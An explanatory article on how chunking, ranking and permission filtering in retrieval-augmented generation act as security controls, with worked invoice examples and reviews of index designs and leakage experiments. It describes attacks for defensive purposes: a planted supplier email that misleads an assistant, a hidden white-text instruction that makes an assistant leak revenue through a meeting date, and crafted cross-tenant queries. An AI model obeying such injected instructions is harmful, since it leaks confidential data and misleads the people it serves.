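# Ranking, filtering and chunking as security controls in retrieval-augmented generation

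## How a retrieval system chooses what a language model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next piece of it. Before the model runs, a search system picks a few passages from a collection of stored documents and adds them to the model's input beside the question. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method's weak points. RAG is useful because a search can supply text missing from the model's training data, such as a company's internal files or anything written last week, without retraining the model.

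A person using an ordinary search engine can glance at a bad result and skip it. In RAG, the language model uses the retrieved text to write its answer, and the user may never see the list of results. The search therefore also has to keep out text the user has no right to see and text written to deceive, though it wasn't designed to do either.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from document to answer into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and the final response. Between ingestion and assembly, the system selects the text the model will read. For example, suppose a buyer in a company's purchasing department types "How soon do we pay a supplier invoice?" The company's index holds six pieces of text, listed here with invented similarity scores.

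| Name | Text | Who may read it | Who wrote it | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | "Reminder: you now pay every supplier invoice within 7 days." | purchasing staff | an outside supplier | 0.91 |
| Memo | "Cash is short. Until March, hold each supplier invoice for 60 days." | finance staff | the finance director | 0.88 |
| Policy | "We pay each supplier invoice within 30 days of its arrival." | everyone | the purchasing department | 0.84 |
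| Exception | "If goods arrive damaged, the invoice waits for the replacement." | everyone | the purchasing department | 0.79 |
| Travel | "We repay travel costs within 30 days of the claim." | everyone | the personnel department | 0.71 |
| Parking | "Visitors park behind the warehouse." | everyone | the site manager | 0.12 |

### Cutting and indexing

Each row of the table is a chunk, the piece of a document that the system indexes, ranks and passes to the model as one unit. "Policy" and "Exception" come from the same document, but once it is cut, the system ranks them against each other as if they were unrelated. The database company Chroma points out in a report on chunking that one chunk may mix relevant and irrelevant text, and that a cut may split a relevant passage in two. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap to reduce the effect of the cuts. Mu and colleagues describe chunk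 size as a compromise between scattered attention and broken meaning. Real chunks are much longer than those in the table. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a comparison of retrieval methods, uses chunks of 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) with an overlap of 100.

Next, a separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores each embedding with a pointer to the original chunk. It can also label each embedding with the document's author, its date, and the groups of people allowed to read it. The permission filter will need these labels because the embedding doesn't reliably record this information.

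### Ranking

When the buyer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too, and the system compares that list with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists taken as arrows in space:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and c is the chunk's. The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For example, if q = (3, 4), then c = (4, 3) scores 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while c = (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The score depends only on the arrows' directions, so doubling every number in c doesn't change it.

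Word matching is the older way to rank chunks, and its standard formula is BM25. Each word that appears in both the question and a chunk adds to that chunk's score. Rare words add more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long chunks. In the six-chunk index, "invoice" appears in four chunks, so the usual rarity formula gives it a weight of 0.44. A word that appears in only one chunk gets 1.54. BM25 works well for part numbers and surnames, while embeddings are better at matching paraphrases.

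Hybrid retrieval runs both keyword search and embedding search, then merges the two ranked lists, commonly by reciprocal rank fusion. In this method, a chunk scores 1 / (60 + its rank) for each list that contains it, and the scores are added. This favors chunks that appear in both lists. A chunk ranked tenth in both scores 2/70, or 0.029, while a chunk ranked first in one and missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016. An enterprise search system described in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026) gives its lists weights of 0.50 for embeddings, 0.35 for keyword search (BM25) and 0.15 for a graph of linked facts.

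At some point the system should apply a permission filter, which compares the reader labels on each chunk with the identity of the person asking. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes this as the common arrangement, with the authorization data stored outside the embeddings and needed during retrieval. Designers can put the filter early or late, and *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, rates late checks as far riskier.

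A second, slower model called a reranker then reorders the best candidates. It reads the question and chunk together, whereas the embedding model processed each alone. The enterprise system just mentioned reranks its top twelve chunks and computes a final score weighted 65% on the reranker's score and 35% on the fused rank. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) reports that modern systems have converged on a fast, broad search followed by slower reranking of a few candidates, to limit computation. The reranker can only reorder chunks that the first search found.

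Finally, the system keeps the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, and pastes them into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. For example, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) split 2,642 pages of a wiki about the game Minecraft into 11,612 chunks, ranked them by a hybrid of BM25 and embeddings, and set k to 5. For 91.0% of 700 answerable questions, the chunk with the answer was among the five. This figure slightly overstates the retriever's performance, because the benchmark kept only questions whose answer a checking model had already found among ten retrieved chunks.

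Top-k retrieval returns a fixed number of chunks and sets no minimum for relevance. If the buyer had asked about pension rules, the example system would still have returned three chunks. Thakur and colleagues also wrote 300 questions whose answers were nowhere in the collection, each opening with a short scene drawn from existing pages. For 71.3% of these questions, the five retrieved chunks included at least one of the pages used for the scene, which was on the topic but did not contain the answer.

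### Three questions behind one score

If k = 3 in the example, the system skips the permission filter, and the reranker keeps the table's order, the prompt contains the email, the memo and the policy. The model then receives three payment terms (7, 60 and 30 days), only one of which belongs in an answer to this buyer.

Whether a chunk is relevant, whether this user may read it, and whether its content can be trusted are three separate questions. The similarity score is at best a rough estimate of relevance. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that similarity measures how close two representations are, while a rule matters only if its condition holds in the case at hand. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) likewise distinguishes text that is on topic from text that supports an answer. The travel rule, for example, scored 0.71 and is worded like a payment term, but it doesn't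 cover invoices.

The relevance score does not indicate whether the buyer is allowed to see a document. The memo ranks second because it is about paying supplier invoices, which is also why the finance department wants to keep it private. If the model tells the buyer that cash is short, the system has breached confidentiality. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI inside companies, notes that many enterprise RAG systems start out selecting documents by relevance alone. It requires a recorded decision, for every retrieval, on whether this person may use this document for this purpose.

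The permission filter does not establish whether a text can be trusted. With the filter on, the memo drops out, and the prompt holds the email, the policy and the exception. The email is still in first place. The filter correctly admits it because the buyer may read the purchasing department's mail, but that permission is no evidence that the email is true. If the assistant answers "7 days", that is an integrity failure, because an outsider's text has changed what the company's own assistant tells its staff. Mu and colleagues name two conditions that a planted text must meet. It has to be similar enough to the question to enter the top-k, and misleading enough to override what the model would otherwise have answered. The supplier met the first condition just by writing about invoices.

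The third failure is displacement, which can occur even when no chunk is confidential or deceptive. Because k is fixed, every wrong chunk that gets in can push out a right one. In the unfiltered list, the exception for damaged goods ranked fourth and never reached the model, so even a model that ignored the email and the memo would have given the buyer only half the rule. Xu and colleagues count availability, the system's ability to answer legitimate questions, as a security objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. Displacement can damage availability without an attacker.

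Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Evidence Crowding*, measured the effect on 400 questions about company reports. For each question they built two pools of candidate passages, both containing the same supporting evidence plus 30 distracting passages, matched for similarity to the question. In one pool the distractors fitted the conditions in the question without answering it; in the other they conflicted with a condition, for example by reporting the wrong year. A supporting passage reached the top ten for 88.3% of questions with the fitting distractors and 73.6% with the conflicting ones. As the number of conflicting distractors rose from 10 to 60, the rate fell from 97.7% to 71.2%, and with distractors chosen for shared vocabulary it fell from 88.8% to 49.0%.

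Those pools were artificial, so Zhou and colleagues also searched an ordinary index with nothing inserted. The first hundred results included supporting evidence for 74.3% of questions, but the first ten did so for only 42.0%. In 43.5% of the cases where supporting evidence first appeared between ranks 11 and 100, deleting conflicting passages moved a supporting passage into the top ten. A trained correction to the ranking raised the 42.0% to 49.2%, leaving most of the gap to 74.3%.

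### Scoring the lists

Search engineers judge a ranking mainly by two numbers, recall@k and nDCG@k. Recall@k is the share of all relevant chunks that appear in the top k. Zhou and colleagues use a looser version, which counts a question as a success if any supporting passage appears in the top k. nDCG@k also takes into account how high the relevant chunks rank. A relevant chunk at rank i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1), which is 1 at rank one, 0.63 at rank two and 0.5 at rank three. The score is the sum of these values divided by the sum for the best possible order.

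The result then depends on which chunks the assessor marks as relevant. A strict assessor marks only the policy and the exception, which this buyer should receive. An assessor who ignores permissions also marks the memo, which is accurate and on topic.

| Chunks in the prompt | Recall@3, strict | nDCG@3, strict | Recall@3, permissions ignored | nDCG@3, permissions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, memo, policy (no filter) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
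| Email, policy, exception (permission filter) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Policy, exception, travel (email removed too) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

If the labels ignore permissions, the list that leaks the memo gets the same score as the list that omits it, so a team that tuned its search on those labels would have no sign of the breach. With the strict labels, the breach does affect the score, but a prompt that opens with the supplier's false claim still gets perfect recall.

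nDCG also fails to distinguish between non-relevant chunks, since it scores them all as zero. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such chunks affect models equally. They gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were either weak distractors or hard ones that tend to lead the model to attempt an answer. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the hard distractors, although standard metrics score the two prompts equally.

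Researchers disagree about whether rank order matters once a chunk is in the prompt. Chroma argues that nDCG is less useful for RAG because models are fairly insensitive to position. Trappolini and colleagues moved a single relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones and, for the one model they plotted, found a U-shaped accuracy curve that was lowest in the middle. That result fits neither Chroma's claim nor nDCG, which steadily discounts passages at lower ranks.

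### Why the model does not repair the selection

A capable model sometimes sets aside a doubtful chunk when a good one is next to it, but not reliably. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that six open-weight models answered correctly unaided, and added a passage with a false claim. The models switched to the false answer in 75.4% of cases. Adding the correct passage as well cut the average to 21.0%, but the rate was only 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one came first, as it does in the buyer's prompt. The six models are small by current standards, at 32 billion parameters or fewer, and had to reply with a single letter, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest systems. The same tests also tried an instruction to use only applicable context. When the passages were true but about the wrong year, place or entity,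 the instruction roughly halved the errors, mostly because the models declined to answer more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was there.

Even irrelevant text affects a model's output. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model completing "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, while adding a sentence that names Munich as the capital lowers it by 2.6. They recovered, on average, 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text by blocking about ten of the model's attention heads (the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another) from drawing on the added text. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet does not normally have.

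Retrieved text can also contain instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers can mark retrieved text as data and train models to give it less weight, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. If the supplier had ended the email with a line telling the assistant to recommend immediate payment, the model would have received that line in the same stream of tokens as the company's own instructions.

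## Why a relevance score cannot enforce permissions

A language model may repeat anything in its prompt, so a permission check has to take effect before the system builds the prompt. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the requirement as a condition. For a question q from a user u, secure retrieval returns only the set

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the collection, d is a document in it, θ is the relevance cut-off, and P is the access policy, which returns permit or deny for each pair of user and document. The condition also applies to chunks if each chunk inherits its document's labels.

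A strict θ cannot replace P, even if a buyer mostly asks about buying, because relevance(q, d) does not include u. Suppose the buyer and an accountant in the finance department both type "How soon do we pay a supplier invoice?" The six chunks get the same six scores both times. The accountant is allowed to read the finance director's memo and the buyer is not, but any rule that uses only the scores gives them the same list, so it either shows the memo to the buyer or hides it from the accountant.

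A threshold fails even if the buyer is the only user. The memo scored 0.88, so θ must be at least 0.88 to exclude it. That also removes the policy (0.84) and the exception (0.79), leaving only the supplier's misleading email.

Users also choose their own questions, so someone who can guess roughly what a forbidden document says can raise its score by wording a question to resemble it. A θ that blocks the memo for one wording may let it through for another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect language models to outside tools and data, describes this attack between tenants, which are customers or departments that share one system. One tenant writes a query whose embedding is close to that of another tenant's private data.

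Some of the defences listed in *Protection Is Not One Event* filter passages by a role the system infers for the user. The decision then depends on u again, but only through a guess at the user's role, which a company's login system usually already records.

P also has weak points. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, that ownership labels stay fixed once a document enters the index, and that the database applies its filters correctly. If someone labels the memo "everyone", the condition still holds and the buyer can read the memo. The guarantee also covers only retrieved text, so a model can still repeat what it learned in training.

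### Where the check can go

Designers have five main places to put P.

| Place of the check | What the system does | Can the model read forbidden text? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Searches an index that holds only one tenant's or role's chunks | No | Several copies of shared documents |
| Pre-filtering before the search | Finds the permitted chunks, then ranks only those | No | Slow when the permitted set is large |
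| Pre-filtering during graph search | Skips forbidden chunks while moving through the index | No | A larger or specially built index |
| Post-filtering | Ranks everything, then removes forbidden chunks before building the prompt | Not if the filter works | Too few chunks left |
| Check after generation | Lets the model read everything, then edits or blocks the answer | Yes | Paraphrased or disguised text gets past |

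People use "post-filtering" for both of the last two rows, which makes published figures hard to compare. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested access control for what an assistant remembers, including a post-filter that removed forbidden items before the model read anything. No forbidden items reached the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* quotes a figure from Namboothiri (2026) that the "retrieve-then-filter" pattern exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of queries. A working filter in front of the model could produce that number only if "exposed" includes text that the search fetched and the filter then removed. The figure is therefore not evidence against filtering before the model reads anything, but it is a good reason to ask any vendor which of the two arrangements it means by "post-filtering".

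Post-filtering has a security weakness even when it removes forbidden chunks before they reach the model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call it the weakest of the three arrangements they compare, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk and only the filter keeps it from the model. Developers often write this filter in the application code, where an ordinary bug can disable it. When Budigi and Sirigiri simulated such bugs in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a few queries leaked data, but none did when the database itself filtered the rows.

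The other two arrangements in that comparison are labels on each chunk and a separate collection for each group. Labels are easy to add but brittle, since a policy change can require relabeling every affected chunk. Separate collections isolate best, but they multiply as boundaries are added. Darapaneni and colleagues combine all three arrangements for an insurer whose claims officers may each see only the claims in their own queue. They use labels for most documents, a post-filter in case the labels fail, and a separate collection for the most restricted class.

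Which computer runs the check also matters. Arceo and Narsing tested gated search with the process run by the user's own software and by a server. Both setups blocked the forbidden documents, but a user who tampers with their own software can skip the gated search and call an ungated one. When the server runs the process, the user controls only the question. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly for confirming the user's identity, while the model took seconds to write its answer through a commercial service.

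Text can also reach a user without passing through the search again. Many assistants save answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that such a cache can give one user an answer written for another, and they recommend dividing it by access class. Conversation history can also keep a chunk in the prompt after the user has lost the right to read it. Arceo and Narsing's design repeats the authorization check at every turn.

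Checks after generation need no change to the index, but software that scans answers for sensitive content works by matching patterns, such as card numbers or health records. *Position*, a Microsoft paper on access control (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), points out that such software can't tell whether a plain sentence came from a document the user may not open. If the memo leads the model to write "expect payment to take a couple of months", there is no pattern to match. Output checks are more useful where the user may read a text but the system must not reproduce it. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of a licensed library whose subscribers may search the books, while the operator must stop the model from copying out whole chapters.

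### What a post-filter leaves

Post-filtering can protect forbidden text and still give the user a bad answer, because it removes chunks after the search has fetched a fixed number of them. The usual remedy is to fetch more chunks than the prompt needs. Suppose the prompt needs k = 5 chunks and the system fetches 25. If the user may read a share s of the chunks, and each fetched chunk is permitted independently of the others, the filter keeps 25s chunks on average and keeps none with probability (1 − s)²⁵.

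| Share the user may read | Average number kept of 25 | Chance of fewer than 5 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 8.3 | 4.6% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 | 90% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 78% |

So the same setting works well for a manager with broad access but almost never for a contractor who is allowed to read only one chunk in a hundred. The system would have to fetch 500 chunks to keep an average of five for the contractor, who would still get fewer than five about 44% of the time. Fetching a little over 900 would raise the chance of getting all five to 95%. Arceo and Narsing also fetched five times k, and recall in their test collapsed as the index filled with other tenants' chunks.

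Real permissions are not independent of the question. Patel, Guestrin and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, measure the dependence with a quantity they call query correlation:

C = average of [expected g(x, R) − g(x, X_p)]

In this formula, x is the question's embedding, X_p is the set of permitted vectors, and R is a random set of the same size drawn from the whole collection. The function g is the distance from x to the nearest vector in a set. C is positive when people's questions lie closer to their permitted text than expected by chance, and negative when they lie further away.

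Correlation is probably positive for most office questions, since buyers ask about purchasing and are allowed to read the purchasing files. In that case, the table above is too pessimistic. But if a buyer asks about redundancies, the 25 nearest chunks might all belong to the personnel department. The filter would then remove all of them, even if the buyer is allowed to read a third of the company's documents, and a public notice about redundancies at rank 30 would never reach the prompt. Patel and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a post-filter has to search the entire collection to find enough permitted results.

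Chunks from one document usually share their permissions too. If the 25 chunks come from five documents, five from each, a user who may read one document in three still keeps 8.3 chunks on average, but the chance of keeping none rises from 0.004% to (2/3)⁵, or 13%.

A post-filter loses no permitted evidence when forbidden items are few. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, it recovered exactly as much permitted evidence as filtering before the ranking did. Each test history had eight distracting items and the post-filter examined twenty, so it never ran out of candidates. This result is weak evidence of how a post-filter would perform on an index with thousands of tenants.

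### Why vector indexes are hard to filter

An alternative is to rank only permitted chunks. An exact search does this by comparing the question with every permitted vector and keeping the best five. Recall is perfect, but the work grows in proportion to the number of permitted chunks. In an index of ten million chunks, each question from a user who may read a third of them requires over three million comparisons.

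Large systems avoid this with approximate indexes, and one of the most widely used is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World). HNSW builds a layered graph in which each vector links to a limited number of near neighbours. The top layer holds a few vectors with long links between them, and the bottom layer holds them all. A search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to the neighbour closest to the question, and drops down a layer when it can get no closer. On the bottom layer it collects a list of candidates and returns the closest. The work grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

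A permission filter can break paths through this graph. To save space, HNSW removes links that look redundant. Suppose the policy chunk could link to both the memo and the exception, and the exception lies closer to the memo than to the policy. HNSW then drops the direct link between the policy and the exception, because a search can go through the memo. The buyer is not allowed to read the memo, so a search that skips forbidden chunks entirely may never find the exception, even though the buyer is allowed to read it.

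The damage is worst for users with little access. If each vector has 32 links and the user may read 1% of the collection, a vector has on average 0.32 permitted neighbours, and 72% of vectors have none (again assuming independence). The search can pass through forbidden vectors without returning them. This preserves confidentiality, since the text stays inside the database, but it wastes effort, as post-filtering does.

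#### A denser graph

Patel and colleagues' index, ACORN, adds more links. HNSW considers M neighbours for each vector, while ACORN considers M × γ. During a search, ACORN looks only at permitted neighbours and follows at most M of them. A simple choice for γ is 1 divided by the smallest permitted share the index must handle. With M = 32 and a smallest share of 1%, γ is 100, so each vector has 3,200 candidate links, of which about 32 are permitted for a user with 1% access. For users with even less access, the system switches to an exact search, which is fast because their permitted set is small.

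The extra links use memory and make the graph slower to build. ACORN saves some of the memory on the bottom layer by storing only the nearest links in full and reaching many of the others in two steps, but construction time still grows by a factor of roughly γ × log γ. A lighter version, ACORN-1, builds an almost ordinary HNSW graph and instead checks neighbours of neighbours during the search. It was 9 to 53 times faster to build than full ACORN, but in the worst case it answered a fifth as many queries per second.

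Patel and colleagues compared the methods at a recall of 0.9, which means that one in ten of the nearest permitted chunks is missing. ACORN handled 2 to 10 times as many queries per second as earlier methods on older benchmarks, and over 1,000 times as many on a collection of 25 million vectors. It does not require the filters to be specified in advance, which suits companies with complicated access rules, but it does not guarantee that a user's permitted chunks form a connected graph.

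#### Links that respect labels

*Filtered-DiskANN* (Gollapudi, Karia and colleagues, 2023) changes the rule for removing links. The index drops the link from a to c in favour of a route through b only if b carries every label that a and c share. In the buyer's case, the policy and the exception share the label "everyone", which the memo lacks, so the direct link stays. Each label also has its own starting point in the graph, so a search begins among permitted chunks.

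The index takes up nearly the same memory as an unfiltered one, and Gollapudi and colleagues report recall close to 100% for labels as rare as one vector in a million. However, the builder has to know the labels beforehand, and the design supports only about a thousand of them. It handles "purchasing or warehouse" by searching for each label and merging the results. Gollapudi and colleagues left combinations with "and" to future work, so a rule such as "finance staff who are also in the German office" would need its own label. *The DiskANN library*, a later overview of the same family of indexes by Krishnaswamy, Manohar and Simhadri, describes support for filters on attributes stored beside the vectors.

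#### Dividing the collection by role

A company could also build a separate index for each role, containing only the vectors that role may read. Searches would then need no permission filter, but a chunk that m roles may read would be stored m times. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a compromise between this and a single shared index. The method groups vectors into blocks that exactly the same roles may read, then copies some blocks and merges others within a storage limit set by the company. In a small example with three roles, fully separate indexes store 1.5 times the original number of vectors, and selective copying stores 1.2 times.

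Merging saves space but mixes forbidden vectors into an index. Han and colleagues estimate the extra search work with an inflation factor, the number of vectors in the index divided by the number that the role may read, rounded up. If a role may read 2,500 of 10,000 vectors, the factor is 4, and a search that normally keeps 50 candidates needs 200. Their method searches the pure indexes first, then widens the search in a mixed index only if that index has a vector closer to the query than the results already found.

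In Han and colleagues' own tests with one role per query, their method was 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters that past users needed most. It was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee, another method of dividing data by role. The advantage disappears for people with very broad access, for whom Han and colleagues recommend a single index with post-filtering. A company that also has users with narrower access may want both kinds of index.

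Some production software already switches between exact and approximate search. The documentation for OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, describes a filtered search that compares the size of the permitted set with other quantities and uses exact search when approximate search would be less accurate.

#### The case of pgvector

pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, shows how a filter inside the database can still behave like a post-filter. A developer writes the permission condition into the query, next to the instruction to sort by similarity, and the two look like one operation. Liu, Guo and Wang (2026), in *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL*, explain the actual order. The vector index returns its nearest candidates, PostgreSQL fetches the matching rows, and only then does it test the condition. The index takes no part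 in the filtering.

According to the pgvector documentation, in a copy published by the database company pgEdge, HNSW examines 40 candidates by default, so a condition that matches 10% of rows leaves four on average. Raising that number to 200 would leave about twenty. For conditions that match few rows, the documentation suggests an ordinary index on the filter column, which lets PostgreSQL find the permitted rows first and compare them exactly.

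Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can also keep fetching candidates until it has enough permitted rows. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains that the developer chooses between strict order by distance and a relaxed order with better recall, and that the scan stops at a set limit. Crunchy Data's *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector* notes that the feature is off by default and uses a limit of 20,000 rows in its example. At that limit, a user permitted to read one row in 10,000 would still get only about two rows.

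Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector as one of the databases that support predicate pushdown, in which the database applies the permission condition inside the vector search. They claim that such databases have perfect recall at any size. The claim holds for an exact search over the permitted rows. With the default HNSW settings, however, pgvector keeps forbidden rows out of the results but can return too few permitted ones, and a user who receives a short or empty list can't tell why.

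### Whose permission counts

So far u has been the person asking, but the answer often goes to someone else. Bhatt and colleagues describe an employee, Alice, whose assistant drafts replies using her mailbox. Bob can send Alice email but can't read her files. He emails her to ask for a meeting day. In the same message he hides an instruction, for example in white text on a white background, for the assistant to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose that day of the month. The assistant finds the figure, $7 million, and drafts "How about 7th May?" Alice sees nothing odd and sends it.

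Every check on Alice's permissions passes, because she may read the revenue figure. A detector for hidden instructions might catch the attack, but Alice's manager could ask for the same figure quite legitimately, so the request alone doesn't settle the matter. What differs is who receives the reply. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want the second half of the condition to hold for everyone involved:

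P(u, d) = permit for every u who will receive the answer

If Bob copies in Charlie, the system must check the permissions of Alice, Bob and Charlie. In a shared document, it must check everyone who can open the document. If any of these people lacks access to a chunk, a system that shows drafts to Alice can ask for her consent to include it, but a system that sends mail automatically must leave it out. If the company has also trained the model on its internal documents, the system can use that model only when every participant has access to all of those documents. Otherwise, it must use a public model.

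This rule would stop the attack on Alice even if nobody noticed the hidden instruction, but it may remove too many chunks. Suppose three recipients may each read a third of the collection. If their permissions are independent, only 1 chunk in 27 is open to all three. A post-filter that fetches 25 chunks would then keep 0.9 on average, and would keep none 39% of the time. If the three work in the same team and have identical rights, the filter would keep 8.3 on average, the same as for any one of them alone. Most groups in a company fall between these two cases. Mixed groups, such as a project with members from finance, sales and an outside contractor, lose the most chunks.

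Bhatt and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for models trained on company documents, though they don't measure this loss for RAG. A model open to all staff can learn only from documents open to all staff, and each more restricted document shrinks the group that may use the model. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found that checking authorization before ranking did not reduce recall, and that an unfiltered search recovered less of the permitted evidence because forbidden items took up places in the results. But recall in that test counts only the items a user was entitled to see, so it can't measure whether an answer became worse because the most useful document was off limits.

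In the invoice example, suppose the buyer asks the assistant to draft a reply to the supplier's email about payment. The supplier is allowed to read the email, having written it, but not the policy or the exception, because "everyone" in the company's labels means every employee. A strict check that both people are allowed to read each document removes the true payment term and leaves "you now pay every supplier invoice within 7 days" as the only payment term in the prompt.

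Asking for consent would help here if the system asks about the source document as well as the finished draft. The buyer would see the policy and approve its use. Alice would see that a reply about a meeting date draws on Project X's revenue, and would have reason to refuse. However, people who get frequent requests may start approving them without reading. The company could avoid the request to the buyer by marking the payment policy as open to suppliers, but someone would have to review the other documents and decide which to open.

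## Experiments that measure retrieval of forbidden documents

To test a permission check, researchers build a collection whose owners they know, ask questions as one user, and count how often the search returns text that this user may not read. The usual score is the cross-tenant leakage rate. It covers only probes, which are questions aimed at another tenant's data:

leakage rate = probes that return at least one forbidden chunk / all probes

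This measure doesn't account for how many forbidden chunks are retrieved or how sensitive they are, so a canteen menu counts as much as a payroll file. Published figures for forbidden retrieval range from 0.2% to nearly 100%, mostly because researchers ask different questions and count at different points in the system.

### Three tenants with 100 documents each

Arceo and Narsing wrote 100 documents of about 512 tokens for each of three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), with some overlap in topics. They sent 300 probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, through each of four set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the search checked permissions and in whether the user's own software or a server ran the process. When the search didn't check permissions, 98–100% of probes returned another tenant's text, compared with none when it did.

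The high leakage rate is weak evidence about the search engine, because two-thirds of the documents belong to someone else and a program that picked five at random would return at least one forbidden document 99.6% of the time. The comparison is more useful, because the same questions and documents gave almost total leakage without the check and none with it. Zero leaks in 300 probes still can't rule out a small true rate.

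Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompts containing tricks, such as orders to override the system's instructions or false claims to a privileged role. Without the check, 80% of these prompts retrieved forbidden text when the user's software ran the process, and 62% did when the server ran it. Plain questions had retrieved forbidden text more often, so the tricks didn't help the attacker, perhaps because an order to ignore instructions isn't close in meaning to any engineering document. With the check, all 90 prompts failed, because the check compares labels and doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

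A separate test used artificial embeddings, built so that chunks from different tenants had a similarity of about 0.95. Without a check, 52% of queries leaked. For every query, the right chunk was still in the top five after filtering, so it must have belonged to the user. The users were therefore asking about their own documents, and the 52% is not a cross-tenant leakage rate as defined above. It is in one way more worrying than the 98%, because these users weren't looking for anything forbidden, but few real departments write documents this similar.

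Filtering also moved the right chunk to first place for every query. Precision@5, the share of returned chunks that are relevant, rose from 0.200 to 0.433, probably because the filter removed chunks without replacing them and so returned shorter lists. Arceo and Narsing present the rise as a gain in quality, but an index holding only the user's own chunks also scored 0.200, the score for one right chunk in five. Shorter lists may still help a model that irrelevant text would distract.

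Evaluating the access policy took less than one of the roughly 19 milliseconds that the check added to a search.

### Recall as the index grows

The same researchers measured how post-filtering affects recall on a database that can't apply the permission condition inside the vector search. The system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed. The last column below is a calculation for comparison. It assumes that the user's tenant owns 100 chunks at every index size, that the system fetches 25 chunks to fill five places, and that a chunk's owner is unrelated to its similarity to the question.

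| Chunks in the index (N) | Recall@5 reported | 100 / N | Recall@5 calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The reported recall equals 100/N at every size, to three decimal places. Measurements on real documents would scatter around a curve, and that curve would be unlikely to be so simple. The artificial data probably explains the shape. The reported values are also about a fifth of the calculated ones, as if fetching extra chunks had made no difference.

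Recall would still fall at a company with 50,000 chunks, but it should fall more slowly because staff mostly ask about their own department's work. The figure of 0.002 is therefore a poor guide for such a company.

### A filter with simulated bugs

Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* compared a filter written in application code with one inside the PostgreSQL database, using a larger collection of 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. The application filter leaked on two of 1,000 queries, and the database filter leaked on none.

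The 0.2% came from bugs that the researchers simulated. They say that the conditions model real faults in application code, but they don't describe the faults or how often they made them occur. The leakage rate in such a test is a product:

leakage rate = chance that the filter fails × chance that an unfiltered search returns forbidden text

With 20 tenants of similar size, the second factor is close to 1, because five randomly chosen documents would almost never all belong to the person asking. If the simulated bugs switched the filter off completely, the 0.2% is roughly the bug rate the researchers set. A company can't use it to estimate how often its own filter will fail.

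The zero also needs a qualification, because a developer could forget the filter in Budigi and Sirigiri's example. The tenant condition is a line in the query, which is as easy to leave out as a line of application code, although they argue that nobody can forget a filter that runs inside the database. PostgreSQL's row-level security is stronger because it attaches the rule to the table, so the rule applies to ordinary queries even when the developer forgets it. Budigi and Sirigiri name this feature as part of their design, but their example query doesn't depend on it.

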